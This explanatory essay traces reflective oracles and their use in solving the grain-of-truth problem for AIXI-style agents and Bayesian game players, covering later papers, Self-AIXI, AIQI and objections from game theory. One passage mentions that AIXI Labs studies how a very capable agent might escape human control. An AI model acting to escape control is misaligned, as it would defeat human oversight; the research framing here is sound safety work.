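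The other paper was aimed at researchers who worked on AIXI. In slides for the conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin that July, Fallenstein and colleagues described Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world. But they considered it "a pretty fundamental flaw" that neither allows for equally powerful systems in the environment. The same conference accepted a second MIRI paper (*Two papers accepted to AGI-15*, 2015), in which Nate Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent in a deterministic world should reason about actions that are logically impossible for it. Reflective oracles were one of several attempts at MIRI to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about.

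The 2016 paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It lists Leike at the Australian National University and Taylor and Fallenstein at MIRI, though by the time of the conference Leike was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI announced that the three had managed to "resolve a longstanding open problem in game theory". It added that game theory had previously lacked a method for designing agents that do well in complex repeated games against opponents of similar strength. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) published the same announcement.

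MIRI predicted that reflective oracles would be valuable for studying games between generally intelligent agents. Leike and colleagues called their solution purely theoretical, but they thought practical approaches could be derived from it because a program can approximate the oracle.

MIRI's announcement claimed more than the paper had established. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The paper referred readers to Leike's doctoral thesis for proofs of the multi-agent theorems that did hold up. Game theorists were also unlikely to come across the work by chance, because all three conferences were for AI researchers or logicians, and both organisations that announced the 2016 paper were known for their concern with the long-term risks of AI.

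### What the researchers did next

According to MIRI, Leike led the work that applied reflective oracles to the grain-of-truth problem, but he changed subject soon afterwards. ML Anthology's page *Leike, Jan* lists two more papers on universal AI in 2017, one about Thompson sampling and one that surveys and tests universal reinforcement-learning algorithms. The same year he published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Christiano and others, in which an agent learns its goal from people's choices between short samples of its behaviour. He published on learning from human preferences again in 2018 and later joined the AI company Anthropic.

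Taylor next worked on uncertainty about mathematical facts, which the 2015 work on AIXI had left out. In September 2016, less than three months after the UAI conference, Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and three other researchers posted *Logical Induction*, which describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. She later moved to Median Group. Wyeth and colleagues thank Fallenstein, the first author of both 2015 papers, for feedback on their 2025 paper.

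Universal AI researchers sometimes needed what the 2016 paper offered but did not use it. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues published a paper on Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses each action by predicting its own later behaviour instead of planning it. Their convergence results require the agent's actual strategy to be among the strategies it considers when it predicts itself. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper assumed this property without constructing any class of strategies that has it. In 2025 they showed that the reflective class does.

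Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, revived the project with Hutter, Leike and Taylor. The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's future, gave him a grant dated September 2023. The manuscript is dated September 2024, and the four posted it in August 2025. Work on the project therefore paused for somewhat less than the nine years between the 2016 paper and this one. In *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth writes that the results had been unpublished for a while. He calls the paper a "journal version" of the 2016 one and adds that no journal has published it yet because peer review is slow.

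### Who has used the result

Some works use reflective oracles in proofs or try to improve on the theorem, while others only mention it. The list below is partial, so it can't show how common each kind of use is.

In universal AI, the main example is the 2025 paper, which repairs and extends the 2016 proofs. Hutter, David Quarel and Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. Wyeth and colleagues cite it for AIXI and for the formal description of a strategy, but they cite the original conference papers for the solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

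Agent foundations researchers discussed the theorem in online essays. One of these, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage*, starts from an AI safety problem in which a machine must learn what a person wants while the two act together. According to the essay, nobody can prove reasonable guarantees for such a machine under fairly realistic assumptions without solving the grain-of-truth problem. It calls the 2016 paper "the most serious attack on the problem to date" and credits it with showing that the problem can be solved at all.

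The essay also suggests improving the result by extending the theorem to subgame perfect equilibria and by making exploration gentler, because Thompson samplers sacrifice many long stretches of play to exploration before they converge. Its author takes the theorem seriously but treats reflective oracles as progress towards a solution, and proposes a different kind of agent as another route.

Other researchers used the reflective version of AIXI to study questions outside game theory. One applied it to thought experiments from Nick Bostrom's book on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers can infer from their own existence and position among other observers. An AIXI that can include equally powerful agents in its hypotheses can reason about which of several agents it is. The answers depend heavily on how many extra bits it takes to describe the same world from another agent's position,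 and the researcher had to assume these numbers. Wyeth also says he relied on the then unpublished results when he worked on a decision theory for agents with a reflective form of Solomonoff induction.

Wyeth has also mentioned reflective AIXI in passing, as evidence that one can overcome some of AIXI's known limits. But he has posed research questions about reflective oracles too, including how close to computable they can be and whether every sufficiently rich limit-computable solution to the grain-of-truth problem can be written in terms of them. If so, it would be harder to regard the oracle as just one convenient trick among several.

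The clearest example from machine learning is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a Google-led paper from outside the group that wrote the original papers. It credits both the 2015 and the 2016 work, uses reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for Bayesian agents, and adds a variant of its own.

No known paper from game theory or economics builds on the theorem. The economics index IDEAS lists the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, but a listing doesn't show that any economist has used it. In the other direction, the 2016 and 2025 papers both cite work in game theory by Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar, and Foster and Young.

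### The AIXI community today

Few people work on AIXI. As a second-year doctoral student, Wyeth thought the community was small enough that he could publish most of his research ideas. In return, he asked anyone who started on one of the problems to tell him, so that they would not duplicate each other's work. Hutter nevertheless receives applications from more students than he can supervise.

He and others have since tried to give the field more structure. They launched a website with a blog and a calendar of research meetings, partly to connect students with other senior researchers and keep collaborations going between conferences. Hutter also hopes to fund some independent researchers. Boumediene Hamzi, who has helped organise the community, planned a reading group on the 2024 textbook.

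The field now has its own organisation, a London non-profit called AIXI Labs. In a job advertisement, it lists a core team of three, with Wyeth as founder and executive director, Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. It offers quarterly research fellowships. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the stipends as roughly £5,000 to £10,000.

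Most of this activity has little to do with the grain-of-truth theorem. AIXI Labs uses variants of AIXI to study how a very capable agent might escape human control, and wants to test its predictions on agents built from language models. The advertised post is to run these experiments, at a salary of £120,000 to £160,000, and requires no previous knowledge of AIXI. The founding of AIXI Labs therefore shows that universal AI has attracted new funding and people, but it is only weak evidence of demand for reflective oracles.

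One project connected with AIXI Labs does depend on reflective oracles. Damini Kusum wrote *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) for a fellowship with PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research, with Wyeth and Ebtekar as mentors. Kusum asks whether a universal predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. Suppose that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The usual guarantees assume that some hypothesis in the predictor's class describes the whole sequence, but here there may be no such hypothesis. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this rule, although a normalised version succeeds.

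Kusum's proof builds a hypothesis $\nu$ that predicts the even bits by the rule and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. With Solomonoff's mixture, this hypothesis may fall outside the class, but for a reflective predictor $\xi$ it is always inside, so dominance applies. On the odd bits the two make identical forecasts, and those terms cancel. On the even bits $\nu$ gives the correct bit probability 1. For every sequence $x$ that obeys the rule, and every length $n$, this leaves

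$$\sum_{t \leq n,\; t\ \text{even}} \ln \frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\leq\; (K + C)\ln 2.$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns the forecasts of $\xi$ into those of $\nu$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If $K + C$ is 50, the total loss on the even bits is at most about 35, however long the sequence. Each even bit to which $\xi$ gives a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least $\ln 2$ to the total loss, so there can be at most 50 such bits. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the odd bits.

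The argument extends to rules that only limit the probabilities. If a computable rule says that the next bit is a 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach that range, whatever the true probabilities within it are. Kusum sees an application in classification, where a predictor has to label a series of inputs that it cannot predict.

Kusum uses the reflective class and its dominant mixture from Wyeth and colleagues but not their equilibrium theorems, since the setting contains a single predictor and no other players. Kusum also shows that any hypothesis a program can compute from a reflective predictor's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. The converse does not follow from dominance, but Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts alone are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

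## The case of universal AI researchers: a foundation to repair and extend

Researchers who work on AIXI accept that it has serious limits. Its hypotheses leave out agents as powerful as AIXI itself, and it treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. Cole Wyeth's essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that universal AI should be the central paradigm for research on idealised agents, although critics often cite these limits as reasons to start again with another theory. Wyeth wants to restate the informal complaints about AIXI as claims precise enough to prove or refute. He expects that researchers can repair many of the faults without abandoning the theory, and that others never arise in practice.

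Reflective oracles are the clearest success of this approach so far. They allow a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself, and they leave the rest of the theory, such as mixtures, dominance and optimal policies, largely intact. Since 2025, Wyeth and others have studied how much can be built on them.

### What the 2016 paper left open

The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues begins with the 2016 paper's failure to properly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In that problem, players hold a separate belief about each opponent's strategy and always play a best reply to those beliefs. The hypotheses in the 2016 paper were instead whole environments, and a prior over these can represent two opponents as acting together. The paper's convergence theorem was about Thompson samplers, which do not play best replies to their beliefs.

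The 2016 paper also did not construct the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs, and it wrongly stated that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

The two settings need different forms of the grain-of-truth property. Both forms require the players' class of strategies to contain a best reply to their beliefs. The weak form also requires that those beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. The strong form instead requires that each player's subjective environment be one of his hypotheses, with a weight $w > 0$. Under the strong form, a player therefore gives any event at least $w$ times its true probability. If $w$ is 1/1000, for example, an event with a true probability of 1/2 gets at least 1/2000. The weak form guarantees no such minimum.

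Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only the weak form, but convergence in unknown games needs the strong form, because the optimality theorem for Thompson sampling assumes that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Convergence also requires the class of strategies to contain the Thompson sampler in place of the best reply. Players who already know one another's strategies have nothing to learn, so they need neither form.

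### Oracles for more than two symbols

The 2016 oracle answers questions about programs that output 0 or 1. Most games offer more than two moves, so Leike and colleagues implicitly encoded each action and percept as a string of bits. This works, but the algorithms must build each action one bit at a time. Wyeth and colleagues instead define a reflective oracle for any finite alphabet.

The difficulty is that if a program might never stop, its output probabilities add up to less than one. Suppose a program for rock, paper, scissors outputs rock with probability 0.5 and paper with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. If the oracle could treat each symbol separately, it could add the missing 0.3 to each one and answer as if rock had probability 0.8, paper 0.5 and scissors 0.3, which add up to 1.6. The new definition gives each symbol its own crossover point, where the oracle's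 answer switches from 1 to 0, and requires these points to add up to one, so the oracle can add only 0.3 in total.

Another problem is that agents output actions while environments output percepts, so an oracle with a single mixed alphabet could complete an agent's strategy by giving the missing probability to a percept. Two separate oracles would not help, because each would have to answer questions about programs that use the other. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle that sorts the symbols into types, and the probabilities must add up to one within each type. This also lets players have different sets of actions. The existence proof is still the fixed-point argument from 2015, except that each program's entry in the table is now a probability distribution over symbols.

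The new oracle can also be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extend a search procedure from the 2016 paper, which works through a list of all possible queries:

- At stage $k$, the search assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ queries, and each answer probability is a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
- It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects any answers that already contradict what the programs do.
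- It then refines the surviving answers for the next stage, and backtracks if no refinement survives.

Because a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives a path through the stages that never fails. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually settles on an infinite path, and the answers along it converge to those of a reflective oracle. But someone watching the search can't tell whether it will backtrack from its current answers.

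### Bayesian players in a known game

For Kalai and Lehrer's problem, Wyeth and colleagues take the class of all strategies that programs with the oracle can compute. They mix these strategies as Leike and colleagues mixed environments, which gives a strategy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and dominates it, meaning that for every strategy $\pi$ in the class there is a constant $c_\pi > 0$ with $\zeta \geq c_\pi \pi$. Each player expects every opponent to play $\zeta$. Some best reply to this expectation is also in the class, so if every player chooses such a reply, $\zeta$ dominates the strategies that the opponents actually play.

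Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over histories and $\xi_i$ the distribution that player $i$ expects. He knows the game and his own strategy, so the two differ only in the opponents' strategies, and for every history $x$

$$\xi_i(x) \;\geq\; \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} c_{\pi_j}\Big)\, \mu(x).$$

In a three-player game, suppose the constant for each of the two opponents is 1/1000. The product is one in a million, so the player's total forecasting error over the infinite game is at most $\ln 10^6$, about 13.8. This bound implies absolute continuity, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. If all players use the same oracle, their play will almost surely eventually stay close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

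Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that these players learn to randomise, since a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is possible because the deterministic best replies may lie outside the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the result is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young.

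They also see the theorem as a Bayesian justification for Nash equilibrium. If an opponent in rock, paper, scissors has mostly chosen rock, a Bayesian player will probably choose paper, and has no reason to randomise evenly just because that is the equilibrium. In the reflective class, players who reason this way still approach equilibrium, because they learn about one another.

In the corresponding convergence theorem for unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues assume prior weights that add up to one and that a program can compute to any precision. This excludes the type of prior that defines AIXI, which uses simplicity-based weights such as $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Those weights may add up to less than one, and a program can only approximate them from below. The mixture $\zeta$ still works with them, but a Thompson sampler has to draw a hypothesis according to the weights, and the draw may never finish.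 Completing each weight separately with the oracle might not help, since the completed weights might not add up to one.

These results are theorems with written-out proofs, but they may not have passed peer review. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, listed the paper as under review in April 2025, and there is no sign that a journal has published it since. Wyeth has posted one erratum, about an appendix theorem that shows how a program can sample from probabilities that another program approximates from below. The proof mentions access to the oracle, and Wyeth says it should not. The theorem's statement does not mention the oracle, and the erratum withdraws none of the results about games.

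### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do later. Practical systems such as AlphaZero also search, but they train a network to imitate the results, which makes later searches cheaper. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), took this idea to its limit and defined an agent, Self-AIXI, that does not search at all. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. After the history $h$, it chooses

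$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action, while AIXI also maximises at every later step.

Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but they gave no class of policies that contains the agent's own policy. This is a grain-of-truth problem with a single agent, because the agent's policy depends on $\zeta$, which must include that policy.

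Wyeth and colleagues proved that the reflective class solves this problem. If $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are computable with the oracle, Self-AIXI belongs to the class, because a program with the oracle can calculate $Q_\xi^\zeta$ to any precision and then choose an action with the same tie-breaking query as in a game.

The convergence proof also assumes that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", which roughly means that it correctly predicts what it would do after actions it never takes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion. He gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island and swims well, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays. It would in fact have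 swum, but never finds out. AIXI avoids this mistake because it plans to jump and then swim.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such failures can happen for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and predict their own behaviour after that. For any number of steps, there is a computable environment, and a choice of the universal machine that sets the prior weights, for which the agent does not converge to the optimal planner. Self-AIXI is a special case of these agents, so it does not always converge to AIXI. The 2023 result therefore depends on its extra assumption.

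Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaced this assumption with exploration. Its version of Self-AIXI picks an action at random with a small probability $\tau$ in each round. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, each action has a probability of at least 0.005, and any sequence of three actions has a probability of at least $0.005^3$, or about one in eight million. This bound stays fixed while the agent's error in predicting its actual future tends to zero, so the agent must eventually be nearly right about what follows each such sequence. Because of discounting, only a limited number of steps matter, so the agent's policy eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. The agent on the island would sometimes jump, though it might also sink by accident. As with Thompson sampling, the criterion does not penalise irreversible mistakes.

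Kim and Lee also define an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts its future reward for each available action, takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and explores at random in the same way. Its future reward depends on its future actions, which depend on its later predictions, so AIQI needs a grain of truth too. Kim and Lee provide one by letting AIQI consider every reward predictor computable with a reflective oracle.

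When several AIQI agents play one another, all of them almost surely play only $\varepsilon$-best responses from some round on. For Thompson samplers, Leike and colleagues had shown only that other responses become ever less likely. But AIQI has to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance and never stops exploring. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires an exploration rate of at most one round in a thousand and predictions that cover at least the next 66 rounds. Unlike AIXI, AIQI can also act badly when it takes over from someone else, because it has learned how good each action is if that person continues to choose.

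Kim and Lee treat the grain-of-truth result as an established tool. They describe the grain of truth as a standard assumption with "a known resolution via reflective oracles", and apply that resolution in only a short paragraph. They work at KAIST in South Korea, outside the group that developed reflective oracles, though they thank Wyeth for reading their paper.

### Joint AIXI

An embedded agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts, while AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside. The most direct remedy is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that the agent explains both by the same rules. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Hutter had raised the possibility in an earlier overview of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Others usually assumed it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no proof that it would.

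Their main negative theorem uses a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 each round and receives that number as its reward. AIXI's mixture gives the correct sequence of rewards at least some fixed positive probability, since the environment is one of its hypotheses. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to all the correct rewards up to round $t$ falls to zero as $t$ grows. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's. The proof adapts the negative result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane.

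The same earlier work also implies that if one rescales Solomonoff's mixture so that its forecasts for the next symbol add up to one, the agent learns to predict every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this also holds for environments that involve chance.

Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce a sequence that misleads it. Wyeth and Hutter have therefore shown that a guarantee is missing, but do not know whether the agent would behave badly.

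Reflective AIXI does not need this worst case, because its own policy belongs to the class it uses for prediction. Wyeth and Hutter call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness", and value it mainly for its computability. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a randomised program can approximate reflective AIXI and improve the longer it runs, whereas exactly optimal AIXI may be harder to compute. One serious limitation, they say, is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent makes itself more capable.

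### A proposal for an embedded agent

Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how agents with limited computing power should think. He asks an easier question, which is how an agent with unlimited computing power should act if it is part of its world. His proposal is a reflective counterpart of joint AIXI. The agent has a reflective mixture $\xi$ over whole sequences of actions and percepts, and chooses

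$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \geq t} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h, a\Big],$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount applied to the reward $r_i$ in round $i$. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Wyeth thinks this should affect how the agent plays against copies of itself, since its own choice is evidence about theirs, but he has not studied such games yet.

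He illustrates another advantage with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, because it plans its future actions and assumes that it will carry them out. Wyeth's agent plans only its present action and predicts the later ones from experience, so it can learn that it tends to misbehave in some rooms and avoid them. He argues informally that its estimates become accurate if the radiation leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring.

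The agent's beliefs are close to those of Self-AIXI, which has separate mixtures for itself and its environment. A program with the oracle can combine the two into one distribution over whole sequences, so the joint mixture dominates this combination. Conversely, the joint mixture's forecasts of actions form a policy in the reflective class, and its forecasts of percepts form an environment in the class, so the combination dominates the joint mixture. The two distributions therefore agree up to a constant factor. Wyeth concludes that an agent that starts with separate models can approximately learn that it is embedded, while one that starts with a joint model can learn that it is not embedded. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because Solomonoff's original mixture does not dominate AIXI's.

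Wyeth also stated a theorem that his agent will act almost optimally in a deterministic environment if it is sufficiently confident that it understands the environment and will keep choosing by its present rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't undervalue actions it would not take, but the agent can be confident about its usual behaviour and still know little about what it would do after an unusual move. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Kim and Lee's exploration might also help, since it would make the agent try the moves it undervalues, but nobody is known to have proved this for Wyeth's agent.

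## The case from game theory: the result answers a different question

Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain how players who do not start in equilibrium can learn to reach one. Universal AI researchers wanted a class that contains its own best replies, and the reflective class does. A game theorist can accept this and still ask how the players came to hold such compatible beliefs. Impossibility results from the decade after 1993 make that question hard to avoid. John Nachbar proved that beliefs cannot be diverse, learnable and consistent with best replies all at once. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players with slightly random, privately known payoffs fail to learn to predict each other. Reflective oracles get around both results, but only if all the players use the same oracle, and that oracle may already determine which equilibrium they reach.

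### Why diverse beliefs exclude best replies

Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and each believes that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Each estimates this probability from past play and best-responds. Unless the estimate is exactly 1/2, the best response is to play either heads or tails with certainty, and it switches when the estimate crosses 1/2. So neither player uses the fixed probability that the other assumes.

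Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this happens in many infinitely repeated games. If the players optimise and their beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that his opponent was certain he would not play. A more general version followed from Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. It considers the set of strategies that each player might use in the other's opinion, and three conditions on these sets:

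- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move, apart from errors in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistency.** For every $\varepsilon > 0$, each player's set contains a strategy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, given his beliefs, after every history he considers possible.
- **Diversity.** For every randomising strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability. And if one player's set contains a deterministic strategy, the other's set contains strategies that respond to it, in almost every round, with any fixed translation of its moves, such as "the same side of the coin" or "the opposite side".

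No beliefs satisfy all three conditions if, for each player, the best payoff he can guarantee with a fixed action is lower than his minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is what he can earn by best-responding when the opponent chooses the most damaging probabilities. In matching pennies, with 1 point for a win, the two payoffs are 0 and 1/2. This version of the theorem holds however patient the players are. If they care little enough about the future, it is enough that neither has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. The prisoner's dilemma meets neither requirement, so the theorem does not rule out Kalai and Lehrer's grim triggers.

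The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy of the player who wants the pennies to match, the evil twin is an opposing strategy that always plays the other side of the coin. Once the player learned to predict the twin, he would expect to lose every round if he kept to his strategy, but to win half of them if he flipped a coin, so his strategy is not a best reply to his beliefs. Diversity puts the twin in the opponent's set, and learnability ensures that the player would learn to predict it, so no deterministic strategy in his set can be a best reply.

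Randomising does not help the player. A randomising strategy can be optimal only if each action it might take is optimal. The deterministic strategy paired with it under the diversity condition would then be optimal too, and that strategy has an evil twin. The argument also works for players who only approximately optimise, a case the 1997 paper had left largely unresolved.

The diversity condition looks modest. It holds for the set that contains only "always heads" and "always tails", and for sets that limit complexity in a natural way, such as all strategies with a memory of $k$ rounds, or all strategies that a program with access to coin flips can carry out. The set of computable strategies without an oracle, the most obvious candidate for a large class in universal AI, therefore cannot contain its own best replies in games like matching pennies.

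### What the reflective class gives up

Wyeth and colleagues checked the reflective class against these conditions. Its dominant mixture makes it learnable, and it contains a best reply to that mixture. It is also closed under simple changes such as swapping heads and tails. It does not meet the condition they call purity, which requires a deterministic counterpart for every randomising strategy.

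Their proof constructs a strategy $\pi$ without such a counterpart. List all programs with access to the oracle as $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and let the two actions be 0 and 1. In round $t$, $\pi$ queries the oracle on whether $T_t$ would play 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If $T_t$ is deterministic, the oracle has to answer correctly, so $\pi$ gives probability zero to the action $T_t$ takes in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so none of them can stay within the actions that $\pi$ might take.

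Ordinary programs have no such strategy. If a program always stops, another program can estimate how likely it is to play heads and tails, find an action whose probability is clearly above 1/4, and choose that action every time. This method fails with a reflective oracle, because the oracle may randomise while the program is making its estimate. The estimate can then favour heads on one run and tails on the next, so the choice that was meant to be deterministic is still random.

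Violating purity is easy, since even a class containing only the equilibrium strategy of matching pennies does it. The reflective class is more interesting because it violates purity while still containing every computable strategy, including "always heads" and "always tails", so a player with a prior over it has a great deal to learn.

Nachbar had suggested relaxing diversity, since he found consistency too attractive to abandon and wanted learnability built into the players' beliefs. He thought a better theory of prudent beliefs might violate diversity because a prudent player would consider his opponent's payoffs. The reflective class instead violates it because its members have access to a source of randomness that they cannot remove.

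The players must also use this source in the right way. If a player of matching pennies broke every tie in favour of heads, he would still be playing a best reply to his beliefs. But his strategy would be deterministic and, by the evil-twin argument, could not belong to the reflective class. His opponent's prior would give it no weight, so the convergence theorem would not cover the pair. The theorem thus restricts which best replies the players choose, as well as what they believe. Defenders can answer that every mixed equilibrium has this weakness, since an indifferent player never has a positive reason to randomise in exactly the right proportions. That is fair, but reflective oracles leave this old puzzle unsolved, since the oracle breaks the ties as equilibrium requires without giving the player a reason to.

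### Players who do not know each other's exact payoffs

Nachbar's theorem limits which beliefs players can hold. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, changed what the players know about payoffs and obtained a negative result for all beliefs and all learning rules.

The impossibility result starts from a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff is changed by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution over an interval of width $\lambda$. The players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then play the resulting game forever, maximise their expected discounted payoffs, and base their forecasts only on the actions they observe. If $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoff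 draws, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts approaches zero, which is a lenient standard.

The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both players of matching pennies forecast well, they cannot both be about to play a definite side, because the one who foresaw losing would switch. So at least one must be randomising, and a rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If she expects her opponent to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, she is indifferent only if her payoffs satisfy one exact equation containing that number, and continuously distributed payoffs do so with probability zero. Her beliefs give one forecast for each of countably many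 finite histories, so the probability that she is ever indifferent is zero. James Jordan had used this kind of argument for such short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended the result to players with any degree of patience, whose strategies can be much more complicated.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable and each strategy in it has a positive weight, so its players cannot have arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal, because the way it completes programs that sometimes fail to stop affects the players' forecasts.

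Tie-breaking gives the oracle similar influence. Suppose player 1 gets 1.3 for a match on heads and 1.2 for a match on tails. If he cares only about the current round, he is indifferent when he expects heads with probability exactly $1.2/2.5 = 0.48$. Let his beliefs give weight 0.9 to player 2's actual strategy and 0.1 to other strategies that together give heads probability 0.3. If player 2 plays heads with probability $s$, player 1's forecast is $0.9s + 0.03$, which equals 0.48 when $s = 0.5$. As long as player 2 is also indifferent, the oracle may set $s$ to 0.5 and so make player 1 indifferent. This is possible because a single strategy has a large weight in player 1's beliefs. If player 2's payoffs came from a continuous distribution, her possible strategies would be spread over a continuum of payoffs, and no single one would have enough weight to shift the forecast.

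So the two theorems are compatible, but the reflective-oracle theorem covers a set of payoffs that has probability zero under any continuous distribution. How much this matters depends on whether one takes real-valued payoffs literally. The theorem applies to payoffs stored on a computer, because they have finitely many digits. But the bound on the opponent's total forecasting error grows without limit as the payoffs become more precise, so for very precise payoffs the theorem guarantees little about any realistic length of play. For example, if each of the four payoffs in a player's table has 20 binary digits, then with a simplicity-based prior those 80 digits can add as much as $80 \ln 2$, or about 55, to the bound.

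Foster and Young also point out that their result concerns the players' own predictions, and that an outside observer may still see regular behaviour. In matching pennies, players who best-respond to the past frequencies of each other's moves end up playing heads about half the time, although they never play the equilibrium strategy or learn to predict each other. An economist who only wants to explain average behaviour therefore doesn't need an oracle.

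### One oracle for all the players

The most serious objection concerns the shared oracle. In an example game, two firms each choose between technical standards A and B. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has three Nash equilibria: both firms choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3.

Let both firms choose by the same kind of oracle query as the two programs in matching pennies. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a firm expects $s$ from A and $(1-s)/2$ from B, where $s$ is the probability that the other firm chooses A. The comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability

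$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(s - \tfrac{1-s}{2} + 1\Big) = \tfrac{3}{4}s + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

This is above the threshold of 1/2 exactly when $s$ is above 1/3. An answer of 1 leads the firm to choose A, and an answer of 0 leads it to choose B. Three ways of answering are consistent:

| Probability that the oracle answers 1 to each firm | Output probability of the comparison program | Why the answer is allowed | Expected payoff of each firm |
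|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The probability is above 1/2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | The probability is below 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | The probability equals the threshold | 2/3 |

The firms have the same programs, payoffs and information in all three cases, so only the oracle can explain why one outcome is worth three times as much as another. Economists turned to learning partly to explain why players end up in one equilibrium rather than another, or in any equilibrium at all, but here that explanation is built into the oracle.

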